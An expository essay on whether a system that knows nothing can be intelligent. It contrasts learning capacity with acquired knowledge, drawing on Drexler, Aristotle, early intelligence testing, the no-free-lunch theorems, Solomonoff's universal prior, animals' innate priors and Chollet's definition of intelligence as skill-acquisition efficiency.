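# Whether a system that knows nothing can be intelligent: learning capacity and knowledge in definitions of machine intelligence

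## The question and the notions it needs

In psychology and in research on artificial intelligence (AI), the word "intelligence" covers both the ability to learn and the ability to perform well with what one has learned. Dictionaries tend to list both. Aalto University's course page *Defining artificial intelligence* quotes Merriam-Webster for "the ability to learn or understand" and, as a second sense, "the ability to apply knowledge". Researchers have not agreed on a definition either. Choi, who proposes a new one in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), notes that the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had collected over seventy by 2007.

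In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk about how advanced AI is likely to develop, Eric Drexler attributed much confusion to this double meaning. He observed that people call a child intelligent for being able to learn, although the child does nothing at a high level yet. They call a senior expert intelligent for solving difficult problems, which the expert could in principle keep doing with the brain's learning capacity switched off. Drexler therefore treats learning and competence as "dissociable components of intelligence". His later essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* mentions a similar condition, anterograde amnesia. A person with this condition can no longer form new lasting memories, but may keep great expertise while learning nothing further.

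The ambiguity seldom causes trouble with people, because quick learners usually end up knowing a lot. But engineers can build a learning process and then use its finished product separately, and Drexler bases an argument about AI safety on that separation.

### The disputed case

Suppose engineers switch on a system that has had no experience. It has no facts, language or practised skills, and on most tests it would do about as well as a random guesser. But it is extraordinarily good at learning. Within an hour of being shown chess games, it would play like a master, and within a day of being given a shelf of medical textbooks, it would diagnose like a specialist. Nobody has built such a system. The question is whether it would be intelligent when first switched on, before it had learned anything.

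On the learning view, the machine would already be highly intelligent in the morning, because intelligence is the capacity to learn and the machine has that capacity in full. The textbooks give it knowledge to apply that intelligence to. On the knowledge view, intelligence lies in what a system knows and can do, so the machine has only potential in the morning and becomes intelligent over the course of the day. François Chollet's definition, which *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes as "skill-acquisition efficiency", is close to the learning view. Legg and Hutter's definition scores an agent by the reward it earns across all computable environments, so learning counts only through the performance it leads to.

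Both sides agree about every fact in the story, including what the machine will score on tests in the morning and at night, so no experiment on the machine can decide between them. They can still argue over which use of the word explains more, and over what people should watch for when someone builds a system like this one.

### Knowledge, competence and learning

*Acquired knowledge* is what a system has taken in from experience or training and can use. It can take any form, including a cyclist's sense of balance and a chemist's facts.

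*Competence*, or skill, is how well a system performs a task now, regardless of how it acquired the ability. A pocket calculator is highly competent at multiplication, though it has never learned anything.

*Learning capacity* is how far and how fast competence can grow with experience. If two people start Greek with the same teacher and the same hours, and one can read Homer after a year while the other needs five, the first has more learning capacity. It is hard to measure because prior knowledge also affects how fast someone learns. Someone who already reads Latin will learn Italian faster than someone who doesn't, and the difference may have nothing to do with native talent. The machine in dispute, which knows nothing, has to learn fast without that head start.

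A *prior*, or inductive bias, is whatever a learner has before its first experience that makes it favour some conclusions over others. A program that can draw only straight lines through its data will predict that a boy who grew six centimetres this year will still be growing at that rate at forty. A prior can mislead, but without one the program could not make any prediction.

*Generalization* is performing well on cases that differ from those already seen. A pupil who practises on forty sums and then solves a new one has generalized, because memorizing the forty answers would not be enough to solve it.

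The last notion is *algorithmic complexity*, also called Kolmogorov complexity. An object's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is its length in bits. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity, because one line of code prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Switching to another general-purpose computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No procedure calculates K for every object, so in practice compression methods approximate it from above.

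Choi uses this notion to separate knowing from memorizing. He imagines a rulebook for answering multiplication questions about numbers of any size. A table with an entry for every question wouldn't fit, because there are infinitely many questions and the book has finitely many pages. The rules of multiplication, however, fit in a short chapter and cover every case. Choi expresses this contrast as a ratio, I = log₂N / C, where C is the length of the system's full description in bits and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if neither helps shorten the description of the other.

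The ratio falls as the book of answers grows. A table of 1,000 answers at 10 bits each scores about 0.001, and a table of a million answers at 20 bits each scores about 0.000001. The book of rules stays the same length while the questions grow longer and the possible answers multiply, so its score rises without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain when its score rises in this way. This definition helps explain why a large store of answers is not yet knowledge in the full sense, but it leaves out learning. The formula has no term for how the rules got into the book or whether the book could ever gain more rules.

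The phrase "knows nothing" has two readings. On the loose reading, the system has a learning procedure and a prior but no acquired knowledge. Such a system is a *learner from scratch*, and the machine in the disputed case is one. On the strict reading, the system also lacks a prior, so after seeing 2, 4, 6, 8 it gives 10 no more weight as the next number than 11 or 500. Someone can defend the intelligence of a learner from scratch without claiming that a system with no prior could learn.

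### How current models learn, and when they stop

Today's chatbots run on neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Before training, the developers set most of the weights to random values, and the network produces gibberish. At this stage, the network and the procedure that will train it together make up a learner from scratch, whose prior comes from the network's layout and the training procedure.

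Training repeats a short loop. The training program takes a stretch of text and has the network assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It compares these probabilities with what came next, works out which small change to each weight would have made the right continuation more probable, and adjusts the weights that way. After trillions of words, the weights hold a great deal of knowledge about grammar, geography, programming and much else, although nobody entered any of it as a statement. Developers usually then train the network further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks approve.

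The developers then stop training and copy the finished weights onto many machines, which answer users without changing the weights. A model in this condition is a *frozen model*. Opinions differ on whether freezing is a weakness. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) quotes a magazine writer's 2021 list of AI's failures. The writer includes the inability to "learn continuously and adapt on the fly" and attributes it to the division between training and deployment. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* presents the same division as an advantage, because developers can control what a system learns and test the result before anyone uses it.

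A frozen model can still adapt in a limited way to material in its current input, though its weights don't change. This is called *in-context learning*. For example, if a user types a dozen sentences of an invented language with their translations, a capable model will often translate a new one. The adaptation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the product saves the text and includes it in a later input. Drexler's amnesiac is a fair comparison here too, since people with amnesia can usually follow a conversation while it lasts.

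In-context learning makes it harder to say how much learning capacity an AI system has, because the training procedure and the frozen model have different capacities. The training procedure's capacity shows in how much competence it produces from a given amount of text, and the frozen model's shows in what it can pick up from a single input. The frozen model's capacity depends on its training, since a network with random weights would learn nothing from the same input. Strong in-context learning in a trained model is therefore poor evidence of what a system could learn from scratch.

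### The same division in Aristotle and in early mental testing

Philosophers distinguished the capacity to learn from the possession of knowledge long before anyone considered whether machines could be intelligent. In *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), Aristotle describes three senses in which someone is "a knower". Any human being is a knower because humans are capable of knowledge. A person who has studied grammar is a knower because he can use it whenever he likes, if nothing prevents him. A person who is now recognizing a particular letter A is a knower in the fullest sense. Instruction changes a person by taking him from the capacity for grammar to the possession of it. Once he has it, he only has to start using it. Similarly, a builder already has the skill he uses when he builds, and Aristotle thinks it absurd to say that building alters him.

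A learner from scratch corresponds loosely to Aristotle's human being who has yet to study. A frozen model corresponds to the grammarian at rest when it is idle, and to the grammarian reading the letter A when it is producing an answer. The fit is loose because Aristotle is discussing knowledge rather than intelligence, and because his capacity for knowledge has no degrees. Slow and quick children have it equally, by being human. He also reserves the most proper sense of "knower" for the person using what he knows, which offers little support for the view that intelligence is the capacity to learn.

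Aristotle's account of learning also differs from modern engineering. Bowin (2012), in *Aristotle on 'First Transitions' in De Anima II 5*, argues that learning, as Aristotle describes it there, preserves the ability it draws on. People have this ability because they belong to a natural kind, and studying grammar doesn't change their kind. Developers who freeze a model keep its knowledge but end its learning, which has no place in Aristotle's scheme. Bowin also draws on the ancient commentator Philoponus to distinguish two starting points for learning, a mere lack of knowledge and a false opinion. A system that learns from scratch starts from the mere lack, so it has no false opinions to give up, though its prior may favor wrong hypotheses.

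The distinction became a practical matter when psychologists began to test people in large numbers. *Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, an article from the period of the American army's mental tests, reports that the average man took intelligence and knowledge to be "essentially synonymous". Psychologists had reasons to object. *Intelligence and Efficiency Tests Distinguished*, from 1919, points out that a school examination shows how much a student has learned but not his capacity, because a weaker student can reach the same mark by working longer. *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency*, from 1915, describes two people who start out equally fast and accurate at adding columns of figures, practise equally often and finish equal, although one had the best available instruction and the other had none. The article finds some ground for judging the untaught person the abler of the two,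 based entirely on how they acquired their skill.

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium in which psychologists defined intelligence and described how they would measure it. V. A. C. Henmon (1921), in *Intelligence and its measurement*, included both senses of the term in his definition, which University of Illinois' *Definitions of Intelligence* quotes as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". The other contributors' definitions varied widely. L. L. Thurstone, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, began with the capacity to inhibit an instinctive reaction, which does not obviously fit either sense.

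S. S. Colvin of Brown University came closest to the learning view. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, he wrote that the most helpful approach is to treat intelligence as equivalent to the capacity to learn. He wanted to exclude instinct, and gave ants, bees and wasps as examples of animals that fit their surroundings almost entirely by it. In present terms, competence that comes straight from a prior does not count. Colvin saw a difficulty for testing, because vocabulary and arithmetic tests measure what someone has already learned, and they reveal learning capacity only if everyone tested has had a common opportunity to learn. He thought this assumption held well enough within one school to conclude that pupils who had learned less had less capacity. That was optimistic, since pupils' homes and interests differ even within a school. The assumption fails completely when comparing a child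 with a model trained on trillions of words, so equal scores on a vocabulary test would be almost no evidence of which learns better.

E. L. Thorndike of Columbia, whose entry opens *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". He valued a test score for how well it predicted performance on other intellectual tasks, and he feared that some psychologists, himself included, had been too confident in inferring inborn capacity from scores. He still kept the idea of native capacity, and he would make allowance for people with poor training. But a machine that has learned nothing gives hardly any good responses, so it is hard to see how it could count as having intellect under Thorndike's definition.

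The argument continues over current AI systems. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer wrote about it in "Two Concepts of Intelligence" for the *Communications of the ACM* site, and then in a post on his own blog, *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* (Meyer, 2026). In the post he answers critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who prefers the name "artificial cleverness" because he thinks AI imitates the output of intelligence without the insight behind it. These critics hold that intelligence requires an understanding that good answers cannot establish. Meyer considers good answers strong evidence of intelligence, though not proof, and holds that anyone who denies the systems are intelligent must produce an experiment in which people succeed and the machines fail.

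Meyer's evidence is what trained models know and can do. They complete "The capital of France is", and they translate a foreign sentence as "he sees her" and then explain why it is "her" and not "she". All of this draws on learning that mostly took place before Meyer entered his prompts. Someone who holds the learning view could accept every example and still ask how much text the model needed to learn these things, which Meyer does not address. A reader comes closer to that question in a comment under the post, suggesting that someone give a system only what people knew before Archimedes or Newton and see whether it finds their laws. Even that system would start with a lot of acquired knowledge.

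## Whether anything can learn without prior assumptions

Strictly, a system that "knows nothing" has no acquired knowledge and no prior. A simple argument suggests that such a system could never learn. Learning means generalizing, and data alone give no reason to prefer one generalization to another. A learner must therefore use something other than data to choose between them, and whatever it uses is its prior.

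A system that learns by rote, storing every answer it meets and repeating it on request, still needs an assumption to act on what it has stored. Suppose it records that a red berry was poisonous on Monday. To avoid the same kind of berry on Tuesday, it has to expect Tuesday's berries to be like Monday's, which is a small generalization.

### Why data do not single out a generalization

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked why people who have always found bread nourishing expect the next loaf to nourish them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument, this inference depends on a principle of uniformity, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish the principle, because the course of nature could change without contradiction, and neither can experience, because every argument from experience already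 assumes it.

Hume doubted that people could stop making such inferences, and he didn't recommend that they do so. He attributed them to custom, a natural instinct that leads someone who sees a flame to expect heat. Scholars disagree about whether he thought the inferences were unjustified or only that reasoning doesn't produce them. On either interpretation, custom is a prior in the sense used here, because a creature without it could eat a thousand loaves and have no expectations about the next one.

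Nelson Goodman added a harder problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if nature is uniform, a learner has to know in which respects. Goodman invented the word "grue". With 2050 as the cut-off date, a thing is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald first dug up in 2051 should be green according to the first generalization and blue according to the second.

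Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on the starting vocabulary. If a language has "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, as its basic words, then its definition of "green" has to mention a date. Goodman proposed that people rightly rely on "green" because they have used it in successful predictions for so long. A learner starting from scratch has no such history, so it would need a built-in preference for "green".

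Tom Mitchell brought the point into machine learning in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than their consistency with the examples. He considered a program that keeps every generalization consistent with its examples and classifies each new case by a vote among them. If the program can express every possible generalization, the vote on any case it has not seen is a tie, so the program can classify only the cases it has stored.

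An example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, shows why the vote is a tie. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule states for each kind whether it is tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the eater tries seven kinds and finds none of them tasty. These results eliminate 254 of the 256 rules. The remaining two disagree about the eighth kind, so that prediction is as open as it was before the first tasting.

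### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert turned this observation into a general theorem, which he presented in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). In its simplest version, a learner sees the correct yes-or-no labels for some inputs and predicts the labels of the rest. Its error is the share of these unseen inputs that it gets wrong. Wolpert then averages the error over every possible labelling rule, giving all the rules equal weight. Under these conditions every learner has the same average error:

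E[L(A(S))] = 1/2

Here S is the set of labelled examples, A(S) is the rule that learner A chooses after seeing them, L is that rule's error on unseen inputs, and E is the average over all target rules. The proof extends the oatmeal example. Whatever the learner predicts for an unseen input, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples agree with that prediction. L counts only unseen inputs because a learner could otherwise reduce its error by reproducing its training data, as Wolpert later explained in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020).

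Engineers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means holding back part of their data, testing each method on that part, and keeping the one with the fewest errors. The theorem implies that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method with the most errors, does equally well on Wolpert's average.

Critics have concentrated on the equal weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that if all possible sequences of sky colours have equal weight, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, green is as likely as blue tomorrow. Other critics, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, objected that nobody can learn in a world with equal weights, by definition, so it is no surprise that all learners tie there. Wolpert wanted to know what anyone could prove about learning methods without assumptions about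 the world, and did not claim that all methods work equally well in practice. He argued that an opponent who changes the weights could just as easily choose weights that favour a rival method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify his equal weights as much as his opponents must justify their own.

Weight can be spread equally in more than one way, so equal weighting does not settle how to represent complete ignorance. Suppose the oatmeal eater instead gives equal weight to each possible *number* of awful kinds, from zero to eight, and divides it equally among the rules with that number. The rule that all eight kinds are awful has weight 1/9. Eight rules have exactly one tasty kind, so each has weight 1/9 × 1/8 = 1/72. After seven awful bowls, the two remaining rules have weights in a ratio of eight to one, so the eater should expect the last kind to be awful with probability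 8/9. An eater who gave every rule equal weight would still put that probability at 1/2, and so could not learn from the bowls.

A system that has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 and gives 10 no more weight than 11 or 500 arguably does have a prior, which is that the past is irrelevant to the future. Whether or not we call this a prior, the system cannot learn the sequence.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also defend a weaker version of the theorem that does not need equal weights. Any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. In the oatmeal case, there is a rule that makes all of the learner's predictions for the untasted bowls wrong. A second learner that always predicts by this rule, whatever it has tasted, will be right every time. The second learner would fail almost everywhere else, but it is enough to show that no learner succeeds wherever success is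 possible.

Many standard procedures, including cross-validation, are only an apparent exception. They take in data and a set of candidate rules or methods, which a person usually supplies, and the bias comes from whoever chooses the candidates. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that such a procedure can be quite general, and that mathematicians can justify it relative to the candidates it receives. But a machine that had only the procedure could not begin to learn. Letting the machine learn its bias from earlier tasks would not help, because it would need a prior to generalize from those tasks to later ones.

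### Whether a preference for simplicity is enough

It might be enough for a learner to expect simple patterns rather than complicated ones, without any assumptions about oatmeal, chess or medicine. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical version of this idea, now usually called Solomonoff's universal prior. Like algorithmic complexity, it links simplicity to short programs.

Fix a general-purpose computer U and give each program p a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and a thirty-bit program has a weight of about one in a billion. The prior weight of a sequence x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x, leaving out those that merely add unused bits to a shorter one:

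M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p with U(p) = x*

The asterisk means that the output may continue after x. M(x) is also the probability that U's output would begin with x if its program were generated by coin tosses. To predict the next bit, the learner compares M(x0) with M(x1), the weights of the two possible continuations. Each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. The learner never rules out a pattern that some program can produce, but it needs more data before it accepts a complicated one.

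On an ordinary computer, this prior favours "green" over "grue" because the program for "grue" has to contain a date and is therefore longer. A computer designed around "grue" and "bleen" would reverse this preference. Goodman's problem therefore remains, because which predicate the prior favours depends on the choice of U.

Lattimore and Hutter apply Solomonoff's prior, M, to Wolpert's problem. They first prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem with equal weights, then replace those weights with a normalized form of M. Their learner sees the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs. They show that, with the new weights, some learner has an average error below 1/2 once there are enough inputs.

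If every training label is yes, their learner predicts yes for the remaining inputs. Otherwise it makes a constant guess that does no worse than chance on average. The rule "always yes" has a short program and keeps some minimum weight however many inputs there are. Competing rules answer yes on all the training inputs and no on some of the others. Their programs have to specify the exceptions, so their weights shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. This gives the learner a small advantage. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak" and note that unequal weights alone would not guarantee even this much, since some unequal weightings are symmetrical enough to restore the tie.

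They get a stronger result for a learner that always chooses the simplest rule consistent with its examples. If the examples are a small share of all the inputs, and the list of inputs is simple to describe, the learner's error rate on the remaining inputs is at most about 2K/m, ignoring some constants. Here K is the complexity of the true rule in bits and m is the number of examples. For a 500-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the error rate is at most about one percent. If the true rule has no structure, K is about as large as the number of inputs, so the bound is above 100 percent and provides no guarantee.

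The guarantee also requires well-spread examples. Suppose the correct label for each of the sixteen four-bit strings, 0000 to 1111, is its first bit. The first eight strings are all labelled 0, so a learner trained only on those will probably settle on the simpler rule "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. Choosing the training strings by coin toss makes this very unlikely.

As with algorithmic complexity, an actual machine could only approximate M or the learner that always finds the simplest rule. But in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary neural networks have a similar bias toward simplicity. Their argument has two parts, one about data and one about networks.

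The data people care about are much simpler than random data. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 has a description at least twenty bits shorter than itself, whereas Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to greatly compress the labels of standard image collections. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, they could still prove useful limits on the errors these networks would make on new rows. They then tested language models on number sequences. Even untrained models with random weights gave higher probability to completions that made the whole sequence simple. Goldblum and colleagues measured simplicity in small languages of their own design, so the result does not show that an untrained network approximates M in general. But it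 is good evidence that the kind of from-scratch learner engineers build starts with a broad bias toward simple patterns.

Hume would not have accepted these findings as a justification for the preference. They show that data have been simple so far, and inferring that future data will be simple assumes the principle he questioned. But a learner does not need to justify its prior to learn, though the prior must suit the world it is in. Hume himself thought custom served people well in this way, perhaps better than slow reasoning would have.

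The appeal to simplicity therefore does not answer the original argument. Lattimore and Hutter themselves describe simplicity as a bias, though one that favours no class of structured problems over another. The appeal does refute the common inference from Wolpert's theorem that every subject needs its own specially designed learner. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present Solomonoff's method as proof that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even when nobody specifies what kind. This supports the view that a system that learns from scratch can be intelligent, because in principle it can learn with only very weak prior assumptions.

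### Whether a prior is knowledge

A defender of the knowledge view could still answer that a prior is knowledge. If so, everything that learns starts out knowing something, and the machine in the disputed case is intelligent in the morning because of knowledge its engineers gave it. The definition of acquired knowledge used here excludes priors, but that does not settle whether they are knowledge in the ordinary sense.

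A prior looks more like a skill than a fact. The learner moves from examples to predictions in a certain way, and it need not store any statement about the world. Gilbert Ryle distinguished this kind of skill, *knowing how*, from *knowing that*. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he describes a boy who picks up chess by watching others play, without ever hearing the rules. The boy knows how to play although he cannot state what he knows. Ryle rejected the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a statement about what to do. Consulting a statement can itself be done well or badly, so it would require consulting a further statement, and so on without end.

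In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argue against Ryle that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. A cyclist who knows how to ride knows that a certain way of moving is a way to ride a bicycle, and she knows it in a practical form that she may be unable to put into words. They answer Ryle's regress by denying that people have to consult what they know before using it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door can use that knowledge to leave a room without thinking about it. On this account, a machine that knew how to learn would know a fact, namely that a certain way of treating examples is a way of learning.

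An older puzzle limits what this fact could do. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still does not draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise to connect these three to the conclusion, and so on without end. Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* concludes that axioms are not enough without rules for drawing conclusions from them.

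The same applies to a learner. Engineers could store the sentence "prefer the simpler rule" in a machine's memory, but it would have no effect until some part of the machine acted on it. A second sentence telling the machine to act on the first would have the same problem. At some point the machine must simply go from data to prediction because of how it works. So a learner's prior cannot consist entirely of stored statements. This makes it misleading to compare a prior to a body of facts, though it doesn't refute Stanley and Williamson, who never claimed that people consult such statements.

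A prior also differs from knowledge in that it can be false. A program that can draw only straight lines will predict that a growing boy keeps growing at the same rate, but it doesn't know this, because it isn't true. The same program will predict well how far a spring stretches under different weights, but only because straight lines happen to suit springs. An engineer who chose the program for that reason knew something about springs, though it would be odd to say that the program did. For the same reason, a bare preference for simplicity is a poor candidate for knowledge. A prior is a better candidate when it includes definite expectations about the world and is there because they are true. Animals may have priors of this kind.

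### What people and animals start with

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that infants have "core knowledge", which *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes as a set of separate, early-emerging systems for domains such as physics, psychology, number and space. Infants seem to expect objects to be solid and to continue existing, and agents to pursue their goals efficiently.

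Infants cannot report their expectations, so researchers measure how long they look. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains the method. An experimenter shows an infant one scene until its attention fades, then a second scene that differs in a chosen way, for instance because one solid object seems to pass through another. If the infant looks longer again, it has noticed a difference. With suitable comparison scenes, researchers can argue that it noticed the impossible event in particular. This does not yet show that the infant *knows* objects are solid, and infants several months old have had time to learn much by watching. Results from newborns are harder to explain by learning. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, infants only a few hours old look preferentially at groups of objects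 whose number matches a sequence of sounds.

Other animals start with even more. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He contrasts artificial networks, which need enormous numbers of labelled examples, with young animals, which he says learn faster because their brains have highly structured connections at birth.

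The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, while a brain has many trillions of connections. Zador infers that the genome must hold a compressed description of the wiring, and he calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) use artificial networks to study how a small description can specify a large circuit that already works. As examples of innate ability, they mention spiders that build webs soon after birth and monkeys that fear snakes.

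The spider has innate competence, since it can build a web without practice. In experiments that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published in 1989, monkeys raised in a laboratory did not fear snakes until they watched videos in which other monkeys appeared to be afraid of toy snakes. When Cook and Mineka edited the videos so that the same frightened monkeys seemed to be reacting to flowers, the viewers did not learn to fear flowers. The viewers had started with a prior about what to fear, but needed experience to acquire the fear itself.

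Drexler observed that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly. If Spelke and Zador are even partly right, the child owes some of that speed to specific expectations about objects, people and number that evolution supplied. An artificial system that needed more examples than a child might therefore still have a better general learning method, but start with less built-in knowledge.

### What is left to dispute

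A system without a useful prior would not learn at all, so the strict reading of "knows nothing" is no longer a serious option. The remaining dispute about systems that learn from scratch depends partly on how much of their success to attribute to the prior. This question can't be avoided once speed is considered, as the bowls of oatmeal example shows.

Each tasting has two possible results, so three tastings can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 rules. A learner that always finds the right rule after three bowls must therefore have excluded at least 248 of the 256 rules before it started. One such learner expects oatmeal to be always tasty, never tasty, or tasty depending on a single feature. That leaves eight rules, because the presence of each of the three features could make oatmeal either tasty or awful. The learner can tell these rules apart by tasting one bowl that is only hot, one that is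 only bright, and one that is only reeking. If the first is tasty and the other two are not, the rule is that hot oatmeal is tasty. Mitchell's unbiased program could not work out the rule even after seven bowls, but this learner can do so after three. However, if oatmeal is tasty only when it is both hot and bright, all three bowls will be awful, and the learner will wrongly conclude that no oatmeal is ever tasty.

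The same trade-off applies to the machine in the disputed case, on a much larger scale. It can master chess in an hour and medicine in a day only if its prior suits both. Its engineers might have built in a great deal about openings and diseases, in which case much of what looks like learning would be the use of their knowledge. Or they might have found a prior broad enough to work on subjects they never considered. A defender of the learning view needs the second kind of machine, which Chollet tries to identify with a definition that counts built-in priors against a system's score. A defender of the knowledge view can admit that such a machine is possible and still deny that it is intelligent in the morning, because it cannot yet diagnose anyone, however good its prior.

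## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet's definition came from his criticism of how AI researchers measured progress. They tested machines against people at chess, Go or a video game and treated each win as a step towards intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that engineers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by writing their own knowledge of the task into the program or by training a weak learner on so much data that it rarely meets an unfamiliar case.

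François Chollet uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of skill that comes from built-in knowledge. For skill that comes from data, he imagines a program that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it could play any video game well, but it would generalize no further after a billion games than after ten. He thinks the neural networks in use when he was writing worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years, beat top players at a version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

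Chess skill shows intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so a human master must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for many other tasks. We cannot infer the same about a machine whose makers supplied the skill. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ-test item and writes it as a program, Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

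The argument is strongest for tasks like video games, where engineers can generate unlimited practice, and weaker where nobody can collect enough data. Chollet himself cites a finding that 30 million driving situations were too few to teach a network to drive by imitation. A car that drove well on any road would have to generalize, so its skill would be evidence of more than a large store of examples. The value of skill as evidence about learning therefore depends on what the system needed to acquire it, and Chollet's formula divides by that quantity.

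### The formula, term by term

Chollet separates an "intelligent system", which learns, from a "skill program", which the system produces during training. The skill program is then tested without further help from the system. In one of his examples, the intelligence lies in a training algorithm for games, while the frozen network it produces has the skill.

For a system that must reach a fixed level of skill, the formula is:

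I = average over tasks T of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ], summed over curricula C

The *scope* is the set of tasks being averaged, and ω is the value the evaluator places on each task. The *skill threshold* θ is the level at which a skill program counts as solving the task, such as winning half its games against a club player. A *curriculum* C is one possible course of training, including the situations the system meets, its responses and the feedback. The probability of that course is p(C). The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the threshold, so a learner that often fails gets less credit.

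The other three terms are amounts of information. Sol is the shortest program that reaches the threshold, and K(Sol) is its length in bits. K(Sol | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Sol given X. IS₀ is the learning system before training, and ISₜ is the system at step t.

*Priors*: P = [K(Sol) − K(Sol | IS₀)] / K(Sol)

*Experience*: E = Σ [K(Sol | ISₜ) − K(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / K(Sol), summed over training steps t

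*Generalization difficulty*: GD = K(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / K(Sol)

P is the share of the solution that the system has before training. It is 0 if the starting system is no help in writing the solution and 1 if the solution can be read directly from it. Only relevant information counts, so an encyclopaedia of botany in memory would barely raise P for a system learning chess.

E is the sum of what each piece of data could contribute to the solution, given what the system has already learned. Repeating a lesson adds nothing to the E of a system that learned it the first time, but if a slower system needs the same lesson a hundred times, all hundred may count, so E can be greater than 1.

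TrainSol is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during training. GD is the share of the real solution that TrainSol and the starting system together leave unexplained. (Chollet's wording describes the share they do explain, but his formula gives the remainder.) Chollet illustrates this with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true. A short rule, "true if above zero", fits both. The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

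GD is zero when the simplest rule that fits the training data is also the right one, so the task adds nothing to the score, however few examples the learner needed. Chollet accepts this because he thinks such a task requires no adaptation. But finding the simplest rule can be very hard. A learner that found it quickly in unfamiliar data would look intelligent to most people, even though doing so would not raise its score.

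### Two systems with the same skill

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two systems learn the same task, whose shortest adequate solution is 1,000 bits long. System A starts with no information about the task and needs a lot of practice. System B's engineers have built in 900 of those bits, so it needs very little practice. Both always reach the threshold, and ω · θ is 1.

| | System A | System B |
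|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | 0 | 0.9 |
| Experience, E | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Generalization difficulty, GD | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Score, GD / (P + E) | 0.20 | 0.04 |

System A scores five times as high as System B, although it used twenty times as much experience. B has the smaller denominator, 1.0 against A's 2.0, but a large prior lowers a system's score in two ways, because it reduces the numerator as well as adding to the denominator. B's starting state leaves only 100 bits of the solution unexplained, so its GD cannot exceed 0.1, and the training program explains 60 of those bits, which lowers GD further. If A learned so slowly that its E rose to 20, however, its score would fall to 0.02, half of B's.

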